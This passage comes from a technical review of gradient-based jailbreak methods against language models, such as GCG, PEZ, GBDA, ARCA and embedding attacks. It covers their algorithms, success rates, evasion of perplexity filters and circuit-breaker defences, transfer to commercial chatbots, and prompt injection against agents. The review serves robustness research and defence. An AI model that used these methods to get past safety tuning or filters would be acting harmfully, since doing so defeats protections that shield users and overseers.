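PEZ clearly outperformed the other hard-prompt methods only on news topics. Wen and colleagues left out the original AutoPrompt, which tests a shortlist of tokens exactly, because they judged that its extra forward passes took too much compute. They instead used a variant that takes a gradient step and rounds, so the results don't show whether PEZ is better than exact evaluation of a shortlist.

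Soft prompts beat PEZ by between 5 and 16 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the search failing to find better prompts, but part may be unavoidable, because perhaps no ten-token text works as well as the best soft prompt. PEZ's prompts had the practical advantage of working on other models. On a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the best version raised accuracy on film reviews from 58.7% to 72.4%.

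None of these tasks required PEZ to overcome safety tuning. All the inventors of PEZ later co-wrote *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which stated that efficient text optimisers of this kind had not been strong enough to attack generative models. It cited the results of Zou and colleagues, who had compared GBDA and PEZ with their own method.

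### Prompts that work beside unrelated text

Rounding works only if a continuous prompt and its nearest tokens have roughly the same effect on the model. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how far the two effects can diverge. They optimised continuous prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with a penalty that kept each prompt close to a chosen text. Of the 62 texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences.

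On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text with an overlap score of at least 94%, while accuracy fell by 2% or less relative to prompts without the penalty. On the fifth, classifying questions by the type of answer, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. One prompt whose nearest tokens exactly matched a line of computer code sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as prompts without the penalty. Choosing a text that correctly described the task didn't help, as accuracy still fell by about 1.5% on average.

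Khashabi and colleagues explain this by the way rounding maps infinitely many points around a token's embedding to that token. A deep network can respond very differently to points that round to the same token. Larger models should be able to vary their responses more, and the drop in accuracy on film reviews did shrink from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

A continuous attack can therefore find a point that works even though the nearest text has nothing to do with the goal. Khashabi and colleagues argue that searching over token weights, as GBDA does, has the same problem, since every mixture corresponds to a point in embedding space. But they deliberately steered their prompts towards unrelated text, so their experiment shows that such points exist, but not how often an ordinary search ends at one. They also didn't measure how well the rounded texts worked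 as prompts, although Wen and colleagues cite them for a large loss of performance after rounding. Some loss is almost inevitable, because the same text can't replace five soft prompts for five different tasks.

### Why these searches fail

Comparing the loss before and after rounding helps identify which part of the method went wrong, which a low success rate alone can't do. If a mixture has a low loss but its rounded version has a high one, the search has found a solution that no nearby text shares. If the loss is already high before rounding, the gradient steps have failed.

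The best-supported explanation is that optimisation finds mixtures that resemble no real token. The evidence includes measurements by Zhang and colleagues and a finding by Bailey and colleagues, reported in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), that optimised soft prompts lie outside the distribution of real token embeddings. It is less certain why models react so strongly to these points. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) suggests that a model encounters only real tokens in training, so its behaviour between them may be very uneven. This is a conjecture, but later methods do limit how far mixtures can spread. Geisler and colleagues did this, and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) does it with penalty terms.

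The evidence that noisy and biased gradients cause failures is less direct. The trade-off in Gumbel-softmax follows from its formula, and experiments outside language models confirm it, but GBDA's results don't show how many of its failures this caused. PEZ is also biased, because it computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. The toy example shows that this can send the copy in the wrong direction, but we can only infer how much it harms PEZ on real models.

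Methods that round to the nearest token have trouble with updates too small to change that token. Wen and colleagues found that FluentPrompt's accuracy depended heavily on the step size, and that the best step size varied between models. Williams and colleagues argue from geometry that a small random move in a space of so many dimensions will often round back to the token it started from. GBDA avoids this problem until the end, because it doesn't round during the search. PEZ reduces it by adding up small updates, but can still spend many steps on one text. In an attack with a fixed request and a fixed target, the gradient stays the same until a nearest token changes, so a run of 1,000 steps may try far fewer than 1,000 different suffixes.

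## June 2023: attacks that missed adversarial inputs known to exist

ARCA and GBDA were first tested only on models without safety tuning. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried both methods on a safety-tuned chatbot, and both failed nearly every time. They then ran the same attacks on test cases for which they had already found adversarial inputs by brute force. The attacks missed most of these inputs, so their failure on the chatbot was poor evidence that the chatbot was robust.

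### Thirty free tokens

Each test case began with an ordinary conversation from a public dataset, cut off after a random number of turns. The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The phrases came from the ARCA experiments of Jones and colleagues. An attack succeeded if the response contained the phrase anywhere.

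Carlini and colleagues attacked three models. The first, GPT-2, had neither chat training nor safety tuning. The second was a version of Meta's LLaMA that they describe as trained to chat but not tuned for safety. The third, Vicuna, is a version of LLaMA tuned further to avoid toxic and other harmful answers.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
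|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

An attack's success rate can be near zero because of the search alone, even on a model without safety tuning. When the free tokens came before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA, which had no safety tuning, than on Vicuna. When they came after the question, its success rate was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, which looks like the effect of safety tuning.

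The small number of successful attacks on Vicuna may still be slightly overstated. In one, the model swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such cases in the outputs they inspected.

### Robust models or weak attacks

A low success rate could mean that Vicuna was robust, with few or no 30-token inputs that would make it produce the phrases, or that such inputs existed but the attacks were too weak to find them.

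Researchers who test image classifiers had faced the same problem. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed planting a solution and checking whether the attack finds it. They retrain only the classifier's last layer, so that it gives one label to images very close to the original and another to a few images at the edge of the range the attacker may use. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, the images at the edge are adversarial by construction, and a good attack should find at least one. They also try a similar number of random guesses to see how hard the test is. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed this test, and stronger attacks broke all 11.

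Carlini and colleagues didn't need to alter the language model, because brute force can find rare inputs in an unmodified one. They took this approach from *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). Their procedure had four steps:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, which will stay fixed and come directly before the output.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, either every possible sequence or a random million, and record what GPT-2 outputs after each.
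3. Keep the fixed text only if the output is almost always the same, and make the rarest output the target.
4. Run the attack on the free tokens in front of the fixed text, and count any input that produces the target as a success.

For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama". But if the preceding text opens a bracket around a first name, the most likely next token may be a closing bracket. The attacker has to find a context that makes the model close a bracket after "Barack", but it doesn't have to be the one that brute force found.

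The targets had a frequency of one in a million. Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of tests and averaged the results. The sets had between 2 and 20 free tokens and targets of different lengths. They also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution had.

| Free tokens, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
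| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

A million random guesses would have a 63% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million target at least once. With its inventors' settings, ARCA would run exact tests on at most 32,000 candidates for a 20-token input, and that many random guesses would have about a 3% chance of success. If Carlini and colleagues used similar settings, ARCA's gradient ranking helped, but ARCA still missed nearly nine in ten solutions.

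Brute force scores 100% only because the test consists of cases it had already solved, and it wouldn't be a practical attack. Carlini and colleagues chose each target after seeing what the model could be made to output, which is also why the targets were harmless. They note that a target chosen in advance might be very hard to reach even by brute force.

The test also used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on safety-tuned models, which are harder to attack. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it. The test was also harder than the toxicity task, at least for ARCA, which reached 84% on that task with GPT-2. The result removes a reason to believe that Vicuna was robust, but it doesn't show that Vicuna had adversarial inputs for the attacks to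 miss.

### Controlling the output from a distance

In its original experiments, ARCA chose the text directly before the output, so it could search for words that the target naturally follows. Here, fixed text comes between the two, either the chat marker (in the toxicity experiments) or the Wikipedia text (in the brute-force test).

A language model computes its first output token at the position of the last input token. If that token is fixed, the attacker's tokens can affect the answer only through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The fixed tokens also make certain continuations more likely, such as "Obama" after "Barack". ARCA dropped from 61% to 2% on LLaMA when the question also came between its tokens and the answer, which suggests how much distance can matter.

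Comparing ARCA's results across the two studies doesn't isolate this effect, because the setups differed. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, compared with under 40% in its inventors' experiments, according to Carlini and colleagues. The inventors used prompts of at most eight tokens and required the output to match exactly.

Successful attacks on chat models can depend heavily on the fixed markers just before the answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) blocked attention from the adversarial suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2, a small Google model. The attacks consistently failed, whereas blocking attention from the suffix to the opening words of the answer made them fail only occasionally. In a second experiment, they used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. When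 they copied the attention outputs at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one, the model complied in most cases. These suffixes came from a later and stronger method than ARCA or GBDA, but any attack in this setting has to work through tokens it can't edit.

### Later tests with planted solutions

A 2024 competition extended the idea to safety-tuned models and harmful outputs. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but manipulated the training data so that a secret string would switch the refusals off. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a separate scoring model.

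Only one string from the 12 submissions worked better than the planted string. The winning team used random search, trying one token swap at a time and keeping it if the score improved. Searching the full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was very inefficient, so the team narrowed the choice in two ways. One was to keep tokens whose embeddings differed unusually between the five models, which an attacker with a single model couldn't do. The other was to keep the 1,024 tokens that, according to the gradient, would most reduce the probability of a common refusal. The string that beat the planted one came from this second shortlist, and the two strings shared no tokens.

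The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used Pythia, a family of open models without safety tuning. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target outputs (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). One score measured how closely the output matched the target, and another how closely the recovered trigger matched a planted one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives output scores of 0.052 for PEZ and 0.056 for GBDA, out of 1. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, reached 0.987 in its best run.

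GCG's triggers nevertheless barely resembled the planted ones, scoring 0.167 on that measure, compared with 0.14 for random sampling. So the models had many working inputs besides the planted ones, far more than ten per target, and a shortage of solutions is unlikely to explain the low scores of PEZ and GBDA.

Under other conditions, gradient descent on mixtures of tokens can find inputs that are known to exist. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested how often several methods could recover the exact input of a tiny model with 33 million parameters. The inputs were random sequences of up to ten tokens, and the methods had access to the probabilities of all 50,257 possible next tokens. SODA, a new method that optimises mixtures of tokens with periodic resets, recovered 79.5% of the inputs. PEZ recovered 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%.

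When the methods had only 25 tokens of output text to work from, SODA's rate fell to 3.6%, and the others did worse. Many inputs can produce the same text, whereas a list of 50,257 probabilities identifies the input almost uniquely. Exact recovery is more than an attacker needs, so a method with a low rate here might still find another input with the same output. SODA's result shows that relaxation can reach real tokens when the loss is informative enough and the input is short. On a model with 3 billion parameters, however, SODA recovered none of the ten-token inputs.

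### Images

Carlini and colleagues attacked four set-ups through images (LLaMA Adapter, LLaVA and two versions of Mini GPT-4) and succeeded in 100% of cases. They used the same toxic phrases and the same kind of target loss as in their text experiments.

In Mini GPT-4, a vision network turns the picture into vectors, and another component converts these into the same form as token embeddings. Vicuna, a language model, then processes them along with the text. The vectors don't have to match the embedding of any real token, so an attacker can use the picture to give the language model inputs that lie between token embeddings. Adding vision did not change Vicuna's weights.

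The attack needed only small changes to the starting image, although Carlini and colleagues had set no tight limit on their size. The average change, measured as Euclidean distance, ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared the same month, also used adversarial images to get past safety tuning.

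These results don't fully isolate the effect of continuous inputs. An image has far more adjustable numbers than 30 tokens do, and adding vision can change the language model itself. LLaVA's developers, for example, retrained Vicuna's weights along with the new component. Attacks on the embeddings of a text-only model avoid both problems.

### Embeddings

In October 2023, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* described such an attack and called it considerably more powerful than attacks on discrete text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) then tested it in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They placed 1, 5 or 20 embeddings after a harmful request, without changing the model's weights. At each step, they moved every number in these embeddings by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. They aimed to make the model open its reply affirmatively. They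 did not limit how far the embeddings could move or try to turn them back into tokens.

The table gives success rates in per cent. "First" refers to the first time the model produced the target opening. "Any" counts a request as a success if at least one response during the optimisation succeeded.

| Model | One embedding, first | One embedding, any | 20 embeddings, first | 20 embeddings, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
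| Llama 2 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 68.5 | 100 |
| Vicuna | 93.7 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| Mistral | 93.1 | 100 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| LlamaGuard | 94.6 | 100 | 95.8 | 100 |

Llama 2 is the most informative case, because the Mistral model had no safety tuning and LlamaGuard is designed to classify text as safe or unsafe, not to chat. A single embedding in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the pixels of a typical image, yet optimising one embedding succeeded on 89.4% of requests. The attack needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative response, which Schwinn and colleagues described as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on text.

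But the measure of success was lenient. A response counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, and the "any" column allows up to 20 attempts. Schwinn and colleagues also had the models continue from the target opening, which by itself makes a safety-tuned model more likely to comply. A separate classifier rated Llama 2's responses as significantly more toxic under attack but found no significant change for Vicuna.

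*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In the original evaluation, embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model, both with this defence. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimiser and starting from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. When they also generated 20 responses per request during the attack, both rates rose to 100%.

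The same attack reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral without the defence. A judge model assessed the responses, and manual checks suggested that it didn't overstate the success rate. Schwinn worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. The result also shows that continuous attacks can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen step size, and make a vulnerable model look robust.

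Embedding attacks require feeding vectors into the model, so they mainly threaten open-weight models. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) studies them in that setting. It is less clear how well embedding attacks predict vulnerability to text attacks. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. Versions that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Among nine other versions, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no reliable correlation, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

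The embedding attacks use the same kind of target loss as attacks on text, but they succeed against safety-tuned models with plain gradient descent. They don't require the result to consist of real tokens, so that requirement must account for most of the difficulty of attacking with text. It could be that no text has the same effect as the optimised embeddings, or that such text exists and the search misses it. The brute-force test showed that searches do miss existing solutions, at least on GPT-2.

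Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text might make safety-tuned models produce harmful output, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove it. Zou and colleagues confirmed it with GCG the following month. By September, Jain and colleagues called the discrete nature of text "only a temporary roadblock".

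## July 2023: gradient guidance joined to random search

Zou and colleagues call GCG a simple extension of AutoPrompt. The main change is that GCG spreads its exact tests over every position in the suffix instead of only one. This made a large difference against Llama 2, one of the harder models to attack at the time.

### The algorithm

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of identical punctuation marks, and repeats four steps:

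1. Compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

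Suppose a suffix has three tokens and a loss of 2.0, and the attacker shortlists two tokens per position and tests three swaps.

| Position | New token | Predicted change in loss | True loss after the swap | In the random sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1.4 | 2.6 | yes |
| 1 | B | −0.9 | 2.2 | no |
| 2 | C | −0.8 | 1.7 | yes |
| 2 | D | −0.5 | 1.9 | no |
| 3 | E | −0.6 | 1.2 | no |
| 3 | F | −0.3 | 1.5 | yes |

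GCG measures the true loss for A, C and F and keeps F, although F ranks last of the six by predicted loss. Choosing the top-ranked swap, A, would have raised the loss to 2.6. The random sample did not include E, the best swap, but a later step may find it.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens for each position. Every token on a shortlist has the same chance of being tested, whatever its rank. The shortlists are also the same length at every position, so GCG doesn't depend on the gradient to identify which position most needs changing. Sampling spreads the tests over many swaps, so a few badly overrated tokens can't use up the whole step, and GCG discards them after the exact evaluation. AutoPrompt and GCG rely on large batches to compensate for the gradient's errors. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models behave abnormally, instead searches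 a small neighbourhood of tokens, where the gradient should be more accurate.

Step 4 compares the copies only with each other, so if every sampled swap makes the suffix worse, GCG still takes the least bad one and the loss rises. This can help the search leave a suffix that no single swap improves, but the last suffix may not be the best. Attackers therefore usually keep the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run.

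In the published experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, k was 256 and B was 512. The shortlists therefore held 20 × 256 = 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps. At each step, GCG tested up to 512 of the shortlisted swaps, or about a tenth, and the random draws could include the same swap twice. Over 500 steps, this took 256,000 forward passes, fewer than testing every possible swap once. At 1,000 forward passes a second, the whole search would take just over four minutes, while testing every possible swap at every step would take nearly four days.

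Testing a tenth of the shortlist is enough as long as good swaps aren't too rare. If one in 100 of the shortlisted swaps lowers the loss, 512 random draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. If only one of the 5,120 does, the chance is below 10%.

Random sampling also makes GCG's results vary between runs. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. Runs from the same starting prompt often ended at very different levels of activation, which suggests the search settles into different local minima depending on its random choices.

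Attackers also have to make sure that the suffix keeps the same tokens when converted to text and back. Users send text, and the model's tokeniser may split it differently. For example, the tokens "foot" and "ball" may come back as the single token "football", which the search never tested. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for comparing text optimisers, includes a filter in its version of GCG that checks for this.

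### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues ran GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA for 500 steps on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For PEZ and GBDA, they optimised 16 sequences at once from random starting points and kept the best.

There were three tasks. In the first, the model had to output one of 100 harmful strings exactly, and the free tokens made up the entire user message. In the second, the attacker optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, and an attempt succeeded if the model made a reasonable effort to comply. In the third, the attacker looked for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones.

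For the third task, GCG sums the gradients from several requests to make its shortlists, and sums their losses to choose a swap. It limits the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates. The search begins with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with all 25.

The table gives success rates in per cent.

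| Model | Method | Exact string | One request | One suffix, 25 requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2 | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

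Zou and colleagues give GCG's success rate at eliciting exact strings from Llama 2 as 57% in their table and results overview, but as 55% in another passage.

GBDA and PEZ missed by a wide margin, even with sixteen parallel attempts. When the goal was to make Llama 2 produce exact strings, their average losses were 5.0 and 4.5, compared with 0.9 for AutoPrompt and 0.3 for GCG.

On harmful requests, the gap between AutoPrompt and GCG was much wider on Llama 2 than on Vicuna. Both methods succeeded on almost every request to Vicuna, so only Llama 2, with its stronger safety tuning, left room for a large difference. Exact strings were harder to produce, and GCG did much better on both models. It succeeded 3.5 times as often as AutoPrompt on Vicuna and 19 times as often on Llama 2, although the gap in percentage points was smaller on Llama 2 (54) than on Vicuna (63). The two models also differ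 in more than their safety tuning, since Vicuna is based on the first LLaMA.

On single requests to Llama 2, GCG led AutoPrompt by 56% to 45%, but with 100 requests a gap of that size could be due to chance. The 88% and 36% in the next column are much further apart, but each comes from a single suffix. The exact-string results provide the strongest evidence because the gap is large, each of the 100 strings had its own search, and nobody had to judge whether the model had complied.

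On Llama 2, a GCG suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones, but suffixes tailored to a single request worked only 56% of the time, even though tailoring should make the task easier. Since one 20-token suffix worked on most requests, many of the failed single-request searches probably missed a suffix that would have worked. Carlini and colleagues had used their brute-force test to find the same kind of failure in earlier attacks, and GCG reduced it but did not eliminate it.

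### One position or all positions

Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt the same shortlist length and batch size as GCG. Both methods used the same gradient ranking and 512 exact evaluations per step, so the researchers attribute GCG's lead to searching all positions at once.

Suppose 1% of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps lower the loss, but all of them are at two of the 20 positions. AutoPrompt has a 10% chance of picking one of those positions, so it wastes nine steps in ten. GCG tests about 26 swaps at each position and has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one improvement. AutoPrompt does search its chosen position more thoroughly, and it would rarely waste a step if the good swaps were spread evenly over the suffix. GCG's advantage should therefore grow as the suffix improves and fewer positions have useful swaps left. This would fit the larger differences on harder tasks, though the success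 rates alone don't confirm it.

The comparison may also have handicapped AutoPrompt by filling its batches with repeated candidates. A shortlist of 256 tokens for one position allows only 256 different swaps, so at least half of a batch of 512 must be repeats. If AutoPrompt draws its candidates at random from the shortlist, as GCG does, it will test about 221 different swaps per step on average, compared with about 487 for GCG using the same amount of compute.

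The original AutoPrompt of Shin and colleagues tests each shortlisted token once, so a shortlist of 512 would have filled the batch without repeats. *TROPT* uses the settings of Zou and colleagues, with 512 candidates drawn from the top 256 tokens, so its version of AutoPrompt also has at most 256 different swaps to test. A fairer test of how the methods choose positions would give both the same number of different swaps. Even then, the extra tokens at AutoPrompt's single position would rank below the first 256, so they might be less useful than the swaps GCG tests at other positions.

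Zou and colleagues suggested that searching all positions could also improve ARCA. The two ideas are compatible because ARCA averages gradients to improve the ranking of candidate tokens, while GCG changes how the search uses that ranking.

### Cost

Jain and colleagues put a GCG attack on two models at 513,000 model evaluations. This matches 512 candidates and one gradient computation per model at each of 500 steps. They estimated that such attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where one to five gradient computations can be enough.

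The compute required is a particular problem for defenders who want to use adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks throughout training and teaches the model to resist them. An attacker can run the search once and reuse the suffix. Jain and colleagues nevertheless argued that compute is the natural limit to set on attacks against language models. Limits on the size of a change make sense for images, where the attacker wants the picture to look normal, but a chatbot's user doesn't need to hide a strange suffix from anyone.

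GCG is still slow on newer hardware. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr applied it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They ran GCG for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One run took about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip. Finding one attack that worked across 18 training tasks took almost 22 hours.

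They compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which a language model writes attacks in ordinary prose and revises them after seeing the target's responses. TAP took about 0.6 hours per run and made the agent carry out the attacker's instructions 44.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for GCG. GPT-5, a much larger model, wrote TAP's attacks on OpenAI's servers, so the running times don't reflect all the computation TAP used. But TAP needed no gradients or other access to the target's internals.

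### Gibberish and perplexity filters

GCG's objective doesn't reward readable text, and most of its suffixes look like gibberish. In one exception, Zou and colleagues found a suffix containing a readable phrase that roughly described the opening they wanted from the model, even though the search had started from arbitrary tokens.

A defender can detect the gibberish suffix by measuring a message's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. At 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. A message with 20 tokens of each kind has a perplexity of about 316. With 180 of the likely tokens followed by 20 of the unlikely ones, the perplexity is only about 35, so a short suffix can go undetected in a long message. Measuring perplexity in short windows prevents this, because at least one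 window will fall mostly or entirely within the suffix.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on requests with GCG suffixes. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without suffixes, so that the suffix, not the request, would trigger the filter. On each of five models, at most 1% of the attacks passed the basic filter, and none passed the version with windows of ten tokens.

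The filter also blocked harmless messages. The basic version rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed version rejected 8.9%. When Guanaco calculated perplexity, the windowed version rejected 16.2%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that discards messages, but suggested that it could select messages for further checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss:

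L = (1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss.

With α at 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the basic filter but were much less successful as attacks. Twenty-token suffixes succeeded 32% of the time and passed the windowed filter 17% of the time. The corresponding rates were 52% and 32% for ten-token suffixes, and 34% and 27% for five-token suffixes. At higher values of α, the attack became useless.

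On images, an optimiser can normally lower the target loss and evade a filter at the same time. GCG must find a token that lowers the loss and also fits the surrounding text, and its shortlist may contain few such tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore attributed the perplexity filter's success partly to the weakness of the optimisers then available. The filter would also be unlikely to reject an attack written in normal prose, like those that TAP produces.

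### Transfer to other models

The result that attracted the most attention in 2023 came from commercial chatbots, which GCG could not attack directly. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried them on the chatbots with 388 harmful requests. They added up the gradients from several models, just as they did for several requests, which works if the models share a vocabulary. Success rates are in per cent.

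| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Best of four suffixes for each request | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. PaLM 2 could also respond to each input eight times. A single suffix was much less reliable, and Claude 2 resisted nearly all the attacks.

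In the run on four open models, success against the commercial chatbots rose during the first half of optimisation and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to the open models. They also pointed out that Vicuna's developers had trained it on responses from ChatGPT, which may explain why suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5.

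Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They used the same combinations of source models and optimised three suffixes for each. They measured success as the change in the rate of harmful responses when a suffix was added, and used LlamaGuard to judge harm instead of checking for refusal phrases. The suffixes transferred to some models, including MPT-7B-Chat, but had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

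Optimising directly on better-protected models didn't solve the problem. Suffixes optimised for either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work on the other. Even suffixes optimised for the 13-billion version raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both sizes together, two produced no harmful responses from either model. These results are hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for one suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, unless success rates depend heavily on the run and on how researchers count successes. Meade and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state how many runs they had made.

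They also noticed that the resistant models had all been tuned on human or automated preferences between responses. Models that had only learned to imitate safe responses were far easier to attack. Preference tuning can't fully explain transfer, however, because attacks transferred to GPT-3.5 even though it had been tuned this way too. GPT-3.5's link to Vicuna is a plausible reason for the exception.

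In *Guiding not Forcing*, a 2025 study of why suffixes transfer, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a slightly modified GCG to optimise 100-token prompts on Llama-3-8B. The prompts succeeded on an average of 18.4% of requests across seven other models, ranging from 0.3% on Gemma-7B to 46.8% on GPT-3.5. Results varied widely even on Llama-3-8B itself, where three runs had an average success rate of 31.5% and a standard deviation of 27.6 points.

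Yang and colleagues blamed the fixed target, because models word and format answers differently and forcing one exact opening can steer the search towards suffixes that suit only the source model. They relaxed the objective by describing the desired opening in the input and scoring only its first few tokens. The average success rate on other models rose to 50.3%. Most of the gain came from the description, which alone raised the rate to 44.8%, whereas the scoring change alone lowered it to 14.1%. Any model can read the description as an instruction, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from better searched tokens.

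In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) reduced the role of luck by optimising 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer between them.

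The model's internal state better predicted which suffixes would transfer. Ball and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Suffixes transferred more often if they pushed the activations away from refusal, and requests whose activations started less far along this direction were easier to attack. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which has stronger safety tuning, also worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. This may be partly because a search on an easy model can stop at a suffix that is just strong enough for that model.

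Attacks transferred far less well to more recent commercial models, as Hofer and colleagues found with prompt injections. They selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks succeeded between 21.7% and 36.0% of the time on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the attacks aimed to redirect an agent rather than overcome a refusal. They also overstate how often a typical GCG run would transfer, because they exclude runs that failed on Qwen3-4B.

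## 2024 to 2026: how much the gradient adds to random search

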